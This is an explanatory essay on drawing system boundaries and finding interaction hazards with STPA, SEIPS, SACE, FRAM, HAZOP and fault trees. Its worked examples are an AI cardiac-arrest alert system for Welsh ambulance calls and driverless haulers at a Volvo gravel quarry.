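System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that models a system as controllers, control actions and feedback. Its standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The first step covers losses, hazards and the system boundary (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*, teaching slides). The later steps trace how the hazards could come about.

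The advice in the STPA handbook, quoted by the open-source software host the Eclipse Foundation, is to draw the boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric vertical take-off aircraft, applies this rule strictly. In that study, designers can manage or redesign anything inside the boundary if the analysis calls for it, and they have no access to anything outside. The rule works well for one manufacturer or for a directed system of systems. Several owners have to combine what they each control before the rule gives a sensible boundary.

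The boundary also determines what can count as a hazard. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI that learns by trial and error, repeats Leveson and Thomas's three criteria. A hazard must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must be a state of the system itself, not a cause inside one component or a condition of the environment. It must also be something people always want to prevent, which excludes any state the system has to enter to do its job.

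For an emergency call centre, "a cardiac arrest goes unrecognised during a call" meets all three criteria. "The caller's phone has poor reception" fails because it is a condition of the environment, and "a call handler is talking to someone in a panic" fails because the centre exists to handle such calls. If the analyst draws the boundary around an AI model that listens to the calls, the model missing an arrest is a hazard. If the boundary also includes the call handler, the same miss is only a possible cause of a hazard, since the handler may recognise the arrest unaided.

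The SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) model comes from healthcare research. Analysts use it to describe a work system through six elements: persons, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. In a call centre, these would include the handlers, the questions they ask, their screens and headsets, the shift pattern, the noise in the room, and external laws and budgets. The analysts then ask how each element affects the others.

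SEIPS helps people remember things they would otherwise forget, because its list includes even the external environment. But its six headings include no rule for where the analysis should stop. They also describe work from the point of view of one workplace, so a software supplier in another country can easily be recorded as a single entry under "tools and technology".

SACE, the University of York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, starts from the machine. Its users define the operating context, which is what the system does without human help, the domain where it does this and the scenarios it may meet there. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes SACE as taking a holistic view of the system and its environment. A written context gives testers definite limits. If it covers only calls in English, a call in Welsh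 is outside it, and somebody has to decide in advance what should happen then. However, analysts may come to treat the people in the context as fixed conditions, even though call handlers will probably change how they work once the AI arrives.

A team can use all three. STPA gives a reason for where to draw the boundary, SEIPS lists what to look for on both sides of it, and SACE provides a format for stating the limits.

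### Three boundaries around an emergency call

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the person who rings for an ambulance often does not realise what has happened, and call handlers miss around a quarter of these cardiac arrests. Each minute's delay before defibrillation, the electric shock that can restore a heartbeat, reduces the chance of survival by 10%. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) set out a plan to study an AI system that might help. The Danish company Corti had developed it, and the Welsh Ambulance Service, which serves about three million people and handles more than half a million calls a year, was considering it.

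Corti's system analyses the call as it happens. One module processes the speech, and another looks for signs of cardiac arrest and alerts the call handler, who makes the final decision. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded the study, called ASSIST. According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, the team interviewed healthcare staff to help define the AI's operating limits and the safety requirements for the clinical system around it. The Welsh service had not deployed the AI when York published its undated case study, *More than research*, so people have foreseen its hazards there, but there is no record of harm.

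Three kinds of loss are possible. If the handler does not recognise the arrest, a patient who would otherwise have recovered may die or suffer brain damage. Another patient may wait too long because the ambulance has gone elsewhere. Bystanders and responders may also be harmed while trying to help.

#### The model

If the boundary is drawn around the model alone, the hazards are recognition errors. *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (Sujan, 2023) reports an evaluation on past calls from Copenhagen in which the AI recognised 84% of the cardiac arrests and ruled out cardiac arrest in 97% of the other calls.

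Callers in Wales differ from those in Copenhagen because they have their own accents and some speak Welsh. When ASSIST began, Corti had trained the system on Danish, Swedish, American English and Australian English, and was still testing it on British English. Few calls about cardiac arrest are in Welsh, so there is little data to train or test a model on. Sujan and colleagues therefore wanted the developers to provide a specific argument and evidence that the system could handle such calls. Poor mobile reception is another hazard at this boundary, as is a caller who speaks neither English nor Welsh. The supplier can study all of these hazards alone if it has enough recordings.

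#### The call handler with the model

A second boundary includes the call handler, which changes what the same test figures imply. *To explain or not to explain?*, which discusses the system in use in Copenhagen, notes that fewer than 1% of emergency calls there concern a cardiac arrest. In a thousand calls with ten arrests among them, a model with the accuracy that Sujan reports would flag about eight of the ten and about thirty of the other calls, so roughly four in every five alerts would be false. A tester who looks at the model may be pleased with 97%, but a handler who finds that most alerts are false may start to ignore them.

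The opposite hazard is that handlers take the absence of an alert as reassurance. ASSIST's interviews and its analysis of the handlers' task also raised questions about whether handlers could tell good alerts from bad ones, whether reading the screen would add to their work at the worst moment of the call, and whether they would lose their own skill at recognising an arrest.

Call handlers use considerable skill to recognise cardiac arrest. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists factors that earlier studies found to affect recognition, including the caller's emotional state and agonal breathing, the gasps that can continue after the heart has stopped. A caller may well describe these gasps as breathing. Sujan found that handlers deal with such difficulties by calming the caller, listening for background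 sounds and rephrasing their questions, for instance by asking whether the patient is gulping for air like a fish out of water.

These questions connect the two parts of the system. The model analyses what the caller says, much of which is in answer to the handler. If handlers come to depend on the alerts and ask fewer questions, the model will have less information to analyse and could miss arrests that it would have recognised in the old recordings. Neither a test of the model on past calls nor a test of the handlers alone would show this. Even a good model can fail to improve recognition in use. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which the alerts did not significantly improve recognition.

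The contents of this boundary also depend on how the design divides work between people and AI. Sujan describes options ranging from no AI to a chatbot that questions the caller, sets the priority and sends the ambulance. In one intermediate design, the handler leads the conversation and decides the priority, while the AI identifies the symptoms and dispatches the crew. Each design removes some hazards and introduces others. For example, the chatbot removes the risk of a handler becoming complacent, but leaves no person to calm the caller.

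#### The supplier, the service, the crews and the caller

The third boundary includes everyone on whom the rescue depends. The caller must be included, although no organisation trains or manages callers. A person in cardiac arrest cannot telephone, so the caller is always a bystander, who has to keep the patient's blood circulating with chest compressions until help arrives. Sujan found that callers may be in a panic, in denial about a close relative, or reluctant to begin compressions. A quicker alert does the patient little good if nobody persuades a reluctant caller to start.

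Including the ambulance crews in the system reveals a hazard like the one in the hospital's reading list. Every alert that the handler accepts sends a crew out at the highest priority, and most alerts are false. One false alarm could leave a whole valley in rural Wales without cover because journeys there are long, whereas in a dense city another crew may be a few minutes away. The error rate may be the same in both places, but the evaluations of the AI took place in cities, and anyone who looked only at recognition would have missed the effect of long journeys.

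Hazards also arise between the supplier and the service. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) describes how ASSIST tried to give Corti access to recorded calls so that Corti could adapt and test the AI for Wales. The first agreements had promised anonymous data, but a voice can identify a person even without a name. The team decided against asking callers for consent because it might distress people who had rung about a dying relative. Regulators gave informal advice, but no one would commit to a binding decision. The negotiations took more than 18 months of a two-year project.

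Under the arrangement that emerged, the ambulance service kept the recordings and Corti's engineers worked on a copy of the AI inside the service's computer systems. Rees and colleagues saw a risk that people might assume whoever controlled the data was also responsible for assuring the AI, which would move the burden from the developer to the ambulance service. Neither organisation had any experience of structured safety assurance, and both relied on outside experts. A hazard analysis should therefore include the possibility that each organisation believes the other has checked the system.

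Corti also doubted whether a local copy could feasibly run apart from Corti's development platform. As with the hospital's hosted tool, this determines whether the AI is a component of the service or a constituent whose owner's promises the service has to rely on.

### People who are easily left out

Most diagrams of an AI product in use show the product and its user. Other people can also cause or prevent losses, including some who never see the product in use.

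Call centre supervisors, for example, decide how many handlers are on shift, whether handlers may overrule an alert without giving a reason, and when to switch off an AI that is behaving oddly. The interviews planned for ASSIST covered call centre managers, risk managers, IT staff and educators as well as handlers and paramedics, so they would have included some of the people who make such decisions.

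The figures also tend to leave out maintainers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often accept a manufacturer's claim that a component rarely fails, and that such claims usually assume proper maintenance. They include in maintenance the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary. If the IT department puts off replacing worn headsets, the sound quality the AI depends on will decline even though nobody has changed the model.

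Analysts may leave out staff who work remotely because they are not in the building when the analysts visit. Preston and colleagues describe ships' operators who now supervise several automated vessels from the shore. These operators may lose their skills, have a poor understanding of what is happening on board and become overloaded when more than one ship needs them. A study that covered only the ship would leave them out. The engineers who send out a supplier's updates also work remotely, and may change the behaviour of an AI in a hundred call centres overnight without having visited any of them.

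Volunteers are a good test of where to draw the ambulance system's boundary. Resuscitation Council UK recommends that dispatch centres alert registered first responders near a suspected cardiac arrest, including one in a private home. It also recommends that the systems that send them protect their physical safety and give them psychological support. If an AI alert can lead to a volunteer being called out, a false alert may send one to a stranger's home for no reason. *The Importance of Safety for Volunteer Responders*, from the European Emergency Number Association, reports a concern that some alerting systems cannot contact volunteers after an alert or cancel the alarm. This gives an analyst a reason to repeat the procedure with the volunteers and the firm that runs their app inside the boundary.

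Finally, the system affects people who play no part in running it. In another study that Sujan describes, researchers interviewed patients and staff about infusion pumps that would use AI to control the flow of drugs in an intensive care unit. Patients worried that nurses would spend less time at the bedside. Nurses added that when they adjust a pump, they also check on the patient's wellbeing. If the pump adjusts itself, that check may no longer happen, and a specification for the pump would be unlikely to mention the check.

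Preston and colleagues recommend drawing a "people map" of all users and stakeholders, as ASSIST did. This precaution seems to take little effort. An analyst can compare the map with the list of losses to identify which losses each person could cause, prevent or suffer.

### How often projects look beyond the technology

Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstrator projects that the York programme had supported. Seven were in health and social care, four in road vehicles and three at sea. The others were in manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, farming and quarrying. For each project, they asked where the team had taken a human-centred approach, meaning one that studies how people, technology and organisation interact. They also judged with hindsight where such an approach would have helped.

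The reviewers found that only ASSIST had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Its team used SEIPS, with observations and interviews, to describe the setting in which the AI would operate. A project on fruit-picking robots had listed hazards with severity scores, but the reviewers could not tell whether its team had considered the full system. Another project had developed a neural network that predicts whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated car. Its report called this human-centred, but the reviewers disagreed because the team had not looked at the setting beyond the driver and the car, although it had involved users in the evaluation. Talking to stakeholders was one of the most common human-centred practices among the 22 projects, but many teams consulted people without describing the work those people do.

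The count of one in 22 is probably a little low. Two of the three reviewers, Sujan and Habli, had worked on ASSIST, and the paper describes no scoring rules that another team could apply. In its table, a project on medication management is listed as focusing on the clinical system rather than the technology. Three further projects, on road vehicles, quarrying and collaborative robots in factories, used STPA. The vehicle project also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which studies how ordinary variations in work can combine to create danger. Both methods can extend an analysis well beyond the product. With a broader definition, the count might be about five.

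Even five of 22 is a small share for a programme devoted to safety assurance, and commercial projects that focus less on it are unlikely to do better. The review cannot show that a wider boundary would have prevented accidents, because the projects were demonstrations and the reviewers did not follow any products into service.

### Disputes about the line

Sceptics ask where a wide boundary would end. A missed arrest may result from the alert threshold, which may depend on the contract, which may depend on the health budget and so on the last election. Kroll and colleagues accept a similarly wide boundary, defining an AI system to include cultural beliefs and political-economic forces as well as models and data. This suits their purpose of learning from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where pressures inside and around the organisation explain much of what happened.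 It suits assurance less well, because nobody can test a political economy or sign a safety case for one.

The procedure implies a stopping rule for assurance. The analyst can stop widening the boundary when doing so adds no new way of causing or preventing a named loss that is within any responsible party's influence. For example, an ambulance service cannot change the health budget, but it can decide how many crews to keep in a rural district within that budget. The analysis would cover the crews and record the budget as an assumption.

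Nested boundaries also limit how much testing is needed. Corti could make a claim about recognition in Welsh, the call centre could make one about handlers who use the alerts, and the ambulance service could make one about patients. Each claim needs its own evidence, so widening the boundary does not mean repeating every test at the largest scale. But somebody has to check that the assumptions behind each narrower claim hold within the next wider boundary.

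Two competent analysts may still draw different boundaries around the same arrangement. The Eclipse Foundation calls the boundary an arbitrary construct that may mark only a division of responsibility. The difference need not do much harm if both analysts write down their assumptions. If one treats the volunteers as part of the system and the other treats them as part of the environment, the second analyst's list should include the assumption that dispatchers can call volunteers off. The two can then compare lists and check whether that assumption is true. This fails if the second analyst never thought of volunteers, which is a good reason to have more than one person draw the map.

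A more serious worry is that a wide boundary spreads responsibility until nobody holds it. When the system includes the supplier, the service, the crews and the public, each can blame the others after an accident. Responsibility may also fall on those with the least power to refuse it. Kroll and colleagues argue that common approaches to AI safety push risk management down to operators and users, and so shift responsibility to front-line developers and consumers. In ASSIST's arrangement, the call handler is responsible for the final decision on each call, but it would be unfair to hold the handler responsible for the alert threshold or the AI's performance in Welsh as well.

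The best reply is to put a name beside each assumption. Part of such a record for the ambulance service might look like this, with job titles that are only illustrative:

| Boundary | Assumption about what lies outside it | Owner | Sign that it has become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Handlers act on alerts, and go on asking their own questions when there is no alert | Call centre manager | Audits of recorded calls find fewer questions about breathing |
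| Handler with model | The supplier gives notice before it changes the model or the threshold | Supplier's release manager | The number of alerts jumps without notice |
| Handler with model | Crews are free to answer the extra urgent calls | Head of ambulance operations | Other emergencies wait longer |
| Supplier, service, crews and caller | Nearly all callers speak English or Welsh | Service's risk manager | Handlers ask for interpreters more often |

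The Welsh service already records and audits its emergency calls, so it could look for the first sign without new equipment. The second assumption is harder to enforce because its owner works for the supplier, which the service can hold to it only through the contract. A collaborative system of systems may have no contract. If nobody will accept an assumption, the space for its owner in the table should stay blank, and whoever decides to go ahead should know about the gap.

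The question of who is entitled to draw the boundary remains open. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, made it central in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He argued that every plan depends on judgements about which facts and people are relevant, and that experts have no special authority over these judgements. He proposed twelve boundary questions in four groups, covering whose interests the system serves, who controls its resources, whose knowledge its designers rely on, and who speaks for the people who are affected but not involved. Planners should answer each question for the system both as it is and as it ought to be. Where the two answers differ, those affected have grounds for a challenge.

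ASSIST shows why the last group of questions matters. Its protocol provided for interviews with ambulance staff at many levels, but not with callers, survivors or bereaved families. When the team discussed using recorded calls without consent, clinicians argued that survival was so low that there was an ethical duty to use them, and suggested that patients might expect it. They may well be right, but professionals were saying what patients would want, and Ulrich would ask who could have contradicted them.

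Nested boundaries do not answer this criticism, since the same analysts could draw all of them. Recording assumptions helps somewhat, because it gives outsiders something definite to dispute. Letting other people draw the map is a more direct answer. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers asked participants to map the system of people and processes around an algorithmic tool, then used the maps in a full STPA. They limited participants to this mapping, the second step of STPA, because the whole method is complex. But the analyst names the losses in the first step, and Ulrich's questions apply most strongly to that choice. Patients and callers can say which losses they would refuse to accept without knowing STPA, so an ambulance service could ask them before anyone draws a boundary.

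## Finding hazards that arise between the parts

After drawing the boundary, an analyst has to find the hazards inside it. In traditional methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take the components one at a time, list the ways each could fail and work out the consequences. This works well for faults such as a cracked brake pipe, but it misses hazards that arise when every part works as specified.

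Leveson and Thomas describe such a case on the coast of Washington state, where ferries carry cars between islands. A rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, which happens to every car parked on a moving ferry. When the ferries docked, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries had both worked. They belonged to different organisations, which had little reason to study each other's designs.

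In another example, a Navy pilot followed the test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature, so the pilot misunderstood what the software would do.

Leveson and Thomas explain when it is safe to study the parts of a system separately. Each part must behave the same alone as it does in the whole, there must be no feedback loops between parts, and it must be possible to examine the interactions in pairs and add up the results. Simple machinery comes close to meeting these conditions, but software and people often do not.

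### How quickly the interactions multiply

Suppose a system of systems has six constituents, any of which can interact. They form 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs. Each constituent is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible selections. One of these is empty and six contain a single constituent, which leaves 57 groups of two or more. An analyst who checks all 15 pairs has still not examined the 42 groups of three or more.

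Ten constituents form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. In general, *n* constituents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups. The number of possible interactions is larger still, because each group can interact in many ways and in different orders.

No team can examine every group of parts, and most groups are probably harmless, so a method for finding hazards between parts is largely a way of choosing where to look. Analysts using STPA trace instructions and feedback, while those using FRAM trace how one piece of work depends on another.

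### STPA, one step at a time

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control by a person, a machine or an organisation. Thomas (2024), in *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, explains that controllers use a process model, their internal picture of what they are controlling, to choose their actions. If that picture is wrong, a controller can give a dangerous instruction even though nothing has broken.

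Suppose an analyst applies the four steps to the emergency call centre described earlier, where an AI listens for signs of cardiac arrest and alerts the call handler.

**Losses and hazards.** The losses are those named earlier, such as the patient's death or an injury to a bystander. One hazard is that a patient in cardiac arrest goes without chest compressions, which could lead to their death. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and turning each into a constraint. For this hazard, the constraint is that a patient in cardiac arrest must receive compressions promptly. The analyst can add a second constraint for when the first fails, for example that somebody must notice and correct the delay.

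**Control structure.** The analyst draws the controllers, with instructions as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. The supervisor directs the handler, the handler instructs the caller, and the caller acts on the patient. The caller's words go back to the handler and the AI, and the AI sends alerts to the handler. The analyst should start with a simple version and add detail later.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways each instruction could lead to a hazard. The table shows these for one instruction, when the handler tells the caller to start compressions.

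| How the instruction becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The handler does not give it | The patient is in cardiac arrest, but the handler goes on asking about symptoms |
| The handler gives it in the wrong circumstances | The patient is lying in a busy road, where a car could hit the caller |
| The handler gives it too early, too late or out of order | The handler waits two minutes for an alert before giving the instruction |
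| The handler stops too soon or goes on too long | The patient gasps, and the handler takes this for breathing and tells the caller to stop |

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst then works out why each of these might happen. Thomas's earlier teaching slides include a sentence to complete, "Controller incorrectly believes X because …". For the first row of the table, the completed sentence might be "The handler incorrectly believes that the AI has ruled out a cardiac arrest because there is no alert on the screen."

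An empty screen can mean at least four things. The AI may have analysed the call and found no sign of an arrest, it may not have enough speech to analyse yet, it may be unable to process the caller's Welsh, or it may have lost its connection. A handler who has taken hundreds of ordinary calls without an alert may always assume the first. This suggests a new requirement that the screen show whether the AI can currently analyse the call.

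A handler can also misunderstand an alert. Suppose a caller says "he's not breathing right", and the AI raises an alert because of those words. The handler may treat the alert as independent evidence, although it is based on the same ambiguous phrase the handler just heard. Displaying the words that triggered the alert might prevent this.

In some scenarios, the handler gives a correct instruction but nobody carries it out. For example, the caller may be unable to hear the handler after putting the phone on the floor to free both hands. The analyst might recommend that handlers first ask callers to switch on the loudspeaker.

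### FRAM, and an evening when nothing went wrong

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM to study how work normally succeeds as well as how it fails. People constantly adjust what they do to fit the time, staff and equipment they have. Each adjustment is usually sensible, but several together can be dangerous.

The analyst begins by finding out how people really do the work, which may differ from the written procedure, and divides it into functions. Each function has six aspects. For "read the next scan" in the hospital with the AI reading list, they might be:

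- input: a scan on the list
- output: a report
- precondition: a radiologist who has logged in
- resource: a working screen
- control: the rule to read from the top of the list
- time: the limit on how long a scan may wait

The output of one function is often an input, resource or precondition of another, so the analyst can trace how a variation in one function affects the others.

Suppose the hospital wants a radiologist to open every unflagged scan within an hour, and on a normal evening the wait is 20 minutes. Three ordinary variations can lengthen the wait. A busy radiographer sends the images in batches, which adds 15 minutes. The tool raises four more false alarms than usual, still within its stated rate, and at five minutes each they add 20 minutes. A handover between two radiologists takes 15 minutes longer because one has a complicated case to explain.

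Any two of these variations leave the wait at 55 minutes or less, but all three together make it 70. An analyst who tested them only alone or in pairs would have found nothing wrong. The three are also likely to coincide, because a crowded evening makes batches more likely, produces more false alarms and leaves more to explain at handover. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore underestimate how often they occur together.

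The hospital could move any scan that has waited 40 minutes to the top of the list rather than forbid these adjustments, which help staff get through the evening. FRAM is well suited to finding this kind of remedy, but it depends on what staff are willing to tell the analyst, and it does not by itself show how often a combination will occur.

### The Volvo quarry

The SUCCESS project (December 2018 to October 2020) tried several methods on one real site, Volvo's Electric Site, a quarry that produces gravel. Mälardalen University in Sweden led the project, with Volvo Construction Equipment and the safety firm Safety Integrity as partners. Its final report, University of York's *SUCCESS* (2020), describes the site.

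At the quarry, workers blast rock from the face, and an excavator feeds it to a mobile crusher. Eight driverless, battery-powered haulers then carry the crushed rock to a second, fixed crusher. The mobile crusher can load a hauler directly, or a person in a wheel loader can do it. A central computer called fleet control gives each hauler its missions, and a traffic system keeps the machines apart. The wheel loader's driver can call for a hauler from the cab and choose a new loading point, and a site operator watches from a control room.

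Safety standards for machinery such as haulers cover single machines and assume that a driver can stop them in an emergency, but a driverless hauler has nobody on board to do so. The project team also considered people the designers might forget, such as a rescue crew that enters the site to help an injured worker while the haulers are still running.

The team classed the quarry as a directed system of systems, meaning one with central management. This made their work easier than it would be on a site where independent firms cooperate, because Volvo's engineers could supply the drawings.

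#### What STPA found, and how much work it took

*Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (Baumgart and Punnekkat) applies STPA to one small part of the site. A worker with a handheld remote control sometimes has to take over a hauler, for example to remove it for repair. The worker sends a request to fleet control, which either refuses it or sends the hauler an "Approve Checkout" message, after which the hauler obeys the remote control instead of fleet control.

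The first brainstorming session produced 15 unsafe control actions for this simplified case. In one, fleet control sends "Approve Checkout" by mistake during normal operation. The hauler switches to remote control although no remote control is connected, and it may keep moving with nothing controlling it.

Baumgart and Punnekkat considered a delayed request for control frustrating but not dangerous. The delay is safe only if the worker has another way to stop a hauler that is heading towards somebody. As with the assumptions about ambulance calls, someone should be responsible for checking that assumption.

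STPA was much harder to apply to the whole site. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat report in *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS* that they had trouble completing either an FMEA or an STPA because of the complexity and the amount of work. A control structure that included everything in the engineers' drawings was too complicated to use. The drawings also left out some instructions that mattered, such as a manager's wave of the hand. Because the machines receive software updates that change their behaviour, a finished analysis would not stay valid for long.

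They made three changes to the method:

1. They drew each constituent as a single box and ignored its internal workings.
2. They described how people would use each constituent, and analysed only the signals involved in those uses.
3. They added a check for signals that change at the same time.

The third change revealed possible trouble when two parties try to alter the state of the same machine at once, which someone studying one instruction at a time could easily have missed. But the first change, drawing the AI as a single box, hides the fact that it has one module for speech and another for signs of cardiac arrest. Using a single box makes sense if the owner of each constituent has analysed its internal workings.

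#### The dispute about combinations

Baumgart and Punnekkat have a more basic objection to STPA. They call it "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems", because analysts examine one control action at a time. In their view, this prevents analysts from finding hazards that depend on a combination of actions, a cascade of failures or a change of state. Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, present STPA as a method for analysing very complex systems and the properties that emerge from interactions.

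The quarry team used Petri nets to find what STPA had missed. These are diagrams in which tokens move between circles to show how a system changes state. Their paper *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* (2019), included in the University of York report, describes how they drew separate nets for a hauler, the remote control and fleet control, connected them and ran simulations with different delays.

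In one simulation, the hauler was in automatic and remote mode at the same time. A real hauler cannot be in both, but the result showed how one could end up in the wrong mode. A worker might hand a hauler back to fleet control by mistake and immediately ask for it again. Fleet control may already have told the hauler to return to automatic mode, and if messages are slow, the hauler can receive conflicting requests. The model had only one hauler with two modes. The team warned that nets for a whole site could become very complex, and that it is hard to show that a net is correct.

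This is good evidence that their STPA missed a hazard, but weaker evidence that any STPA would have to miss it. The conflict arises because fleet control and the hauler have conflicting information about who is in charge, and analysts look for mistaken information of this kind when writing loss scenarios. An unsafe control action also includes its context, so an analyst could have written "the worker requests control while the hauler is still returning to automatic mode", and "impossible" is too strong. But the analyst would have to think of that context first, and the four basic steps don't reliably lead to it, whereas the simulation produced it without anyone having to think of it.

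The final report also sorts hazards by how well the team could find them with STPA. The team could find errors in the messages between machines, and could find messages that sender and receiver understand differently only after adding this possibility to the list of things to check. Hazards from shared resources or from machines being close together did not follow directly from the control structure. Whenever the site changed its routes or added machines, the team would have to revisit the whole diagram.

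#### HAZOP and fault trees

The project also adapted two older methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, experts apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each feature of a design and discuss the consequences. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

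Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, applied both methods to the quarry. They divided the site into eight systems and adapted the guide words to messages between machines. "More", for instance, could mean that a message goes to too many machines or arrives twice, and "reverse" that sender and receiver have changed places. Two entries from their worksheets show what this produced:

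| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The position of the wheel loader arrives late | Loss of the satellite signal, or interference with a communication link | The hauler comes too close to another machine | Short-range radio beside the road |
| Incorrect | A hauler receives the wrong mission or route | A person gives the wrong command, and the system does not detect it | The hauler enters an area where people are working | An efficient networking protocol |

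The first remedy might help, but the second does not address the cause listed beside it, because an efficient network would deliver a person's wrong command as reliably as a right one. A better remedy would be for the system to reject a mission that leads through an occupied area. HAZOP helped the team find the deviation, but the worksheet had no step for checking that the remedy fitted the cause.

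Muram and colleagues then built fault trees for human injury, machine damage and mission failure. The tree for injury includes collisions, failed sensors, bad weather and lost communication. They judged communication failure to be the most vulnerable point, but the published trees contain no probabilities to support that ranking. They also concluded that all three unwanted events result from failed communication or failed components. Because the trees consist mainly of failures, they could hardly have led to any other conclusion, and they would not include a case like the disabled rental cars.

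Ali and Punnekkat's *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation* (2023), a later study from the same university, shows what the owners of separate fault trees can learn by combining them. It examines an underground mine where driverless machines would share a tunnel with vehicles driven by people. Ali and Punnekkat analysed each constituent separately with established methods, then used a software tool to link the results. In one chain of events, somebody fails to update the traffic system's software, the software fails, the driverless machines lose contact with the traffic system and a collision follows. The tool can also show that a safeguard in one constituent would protect another.

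This is useful where separate owners already have analyses of their own machines. But the tool accepts only fault trees, event trees and FMEA results, so it links faults that somebody has already listed and would not reveal a hazard that arises without a fault.

The quarry team eventually proposed a process called SafeSoS, which Javed, Muram and Punnekkat explain in *Controlling interactions with other systems*. Analysts first describe the whole site and its uses, then the interactions between constituents, and finally each constituent. They apply HAZOP guide words to these descriptions. The process deals with two earlier difficulties, missing documentation and excessive detail, but it relies on the analysts to notice combinations of deviations.

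#### The digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, used to test that system. The team built theirs from the simulators Volvo uses to train machine operators. They added driverless haulers, each with software to avoid collisions, and ran three scenarios with two haulers.

In the first scenario, both haulers received correct missions and completed them. In the second, one hauler received a wrong section of route. It found its own way back and finished late, but an unplanned route could take a hauler past people who did not expect it. In the third, another wrong section of route sent two haulers towards each other on a fast path. The collision-avoidance software was working, but the haulers did not have enough time to brake, and they crashed.

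The third scenario is the project's clearest example of a hazard that arises between parts. A single hauler tested on its own might well have passed a collision-avoidance test, because the danger depended on the mission, the permitted speed and the position of the other machine.

The simulation is less convincing as a prediction. The report lists path speeds of 20 and 50 metres per second, the higher of which is 180 kilometres per hour. That is probably a mistake in the units, since elsewhere the report gives a limit of 20 kilometres per hour for haulers entering the loading area. If the simulated haulers did travel at the listed speeds, we can learn little about the quarry from the crash. The team had also already identified a wrong mission as an unsafe control action, so the twin's new finding was that collision avoidance might not be enough to deal with it.

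#### The geofences

The team's main protection against such hazards was the geofence, a virtual boundary around an area, a machine or a person. They defined four kinds:

- A static geofence stays in place, for example around an area that haulers must never enter.
- A dynamic geofence appears when something happens. If a machine develops a dangerous fault, the system closes the surrounding area and orders nearby haulers to leave.
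- A periodic geofence applies only at certain times.
- A conditional geofence depends on some other event. If a path is blocked, a hauler may have to wait until a machine with a human driver has made a new one, and then follow it.

The team combined these with rules for crowded places. Only one hauler may stand at the loading point at a time. The next must queue until the first has left, and may then enter at no more than 20 kilometres per hour.

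A static geofence still restricts a hauler that has lost contact with the server, so it helps against the communication failures in the fault trees. But it only works if the hauler knows where it is. A wrong satellite position, one of the hazards in the HAZOP study, could send the hauler off course and defeat the geofence at the same time. The geofences therefore need a position source that does not fail together with the one used for steering.

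### Extending STPA to teams of controllers

Some of the quarry's most difficult hazards arose when a worker and fleet control could both command the same hauler. Andrew Kopeikin, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has extended STPA to cover teams that share control in this way. His thesis supervisor was Nancy Leveson, who originated the theory behind STPA. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) call STPA powerful but say it needs more guidance to handle collaboration systematically. They partly agree with the quarry team on this.

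Kopeikin and colleagues describe nine patterns that occur in teams. For example, members may coordinate with one another, share authority over the same process or transfer it, and they have to keep their understanding of the situation consistent. The team's membership, hierarchy and lines of communication may also change during the work. The researchers looked for these patterns in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Systems that were not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use, although the sample was not meant to represent all systems.

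The extended method looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. At the quarry, the two controllers would be the worker with the remote control and fleet control, and the two commands "drive" and "stop". Each controller can give or withhold each command, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The analyst asks in what circumstances each could be dangerous:

- Neither controller says "stop" because each believes that the other is responsible. This is a gap in authority.
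- Both say "drive" but have different destinations in mind. Their authority overlaps.
- One says "drive" and the other "stop", and nobody has decided which command the hauler should obey.

The order also matters. If the worker's control ends before fleet control's begins, the hauler briefly has no controller. If fleet control's begins first, the hauler may have two controllers at once. When two controllers each take one action, the start or end of one action can come before the start or end of the other in eight ways.

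A third controller with the same two commands would raise the number of combinations from 16 to 64. Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming method, described in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), keeps the number manageable by using an algorithm that works with more abstract groups of combinations and automates part of the search. Kopeikin then looks for causes among the nine features of teamwork.

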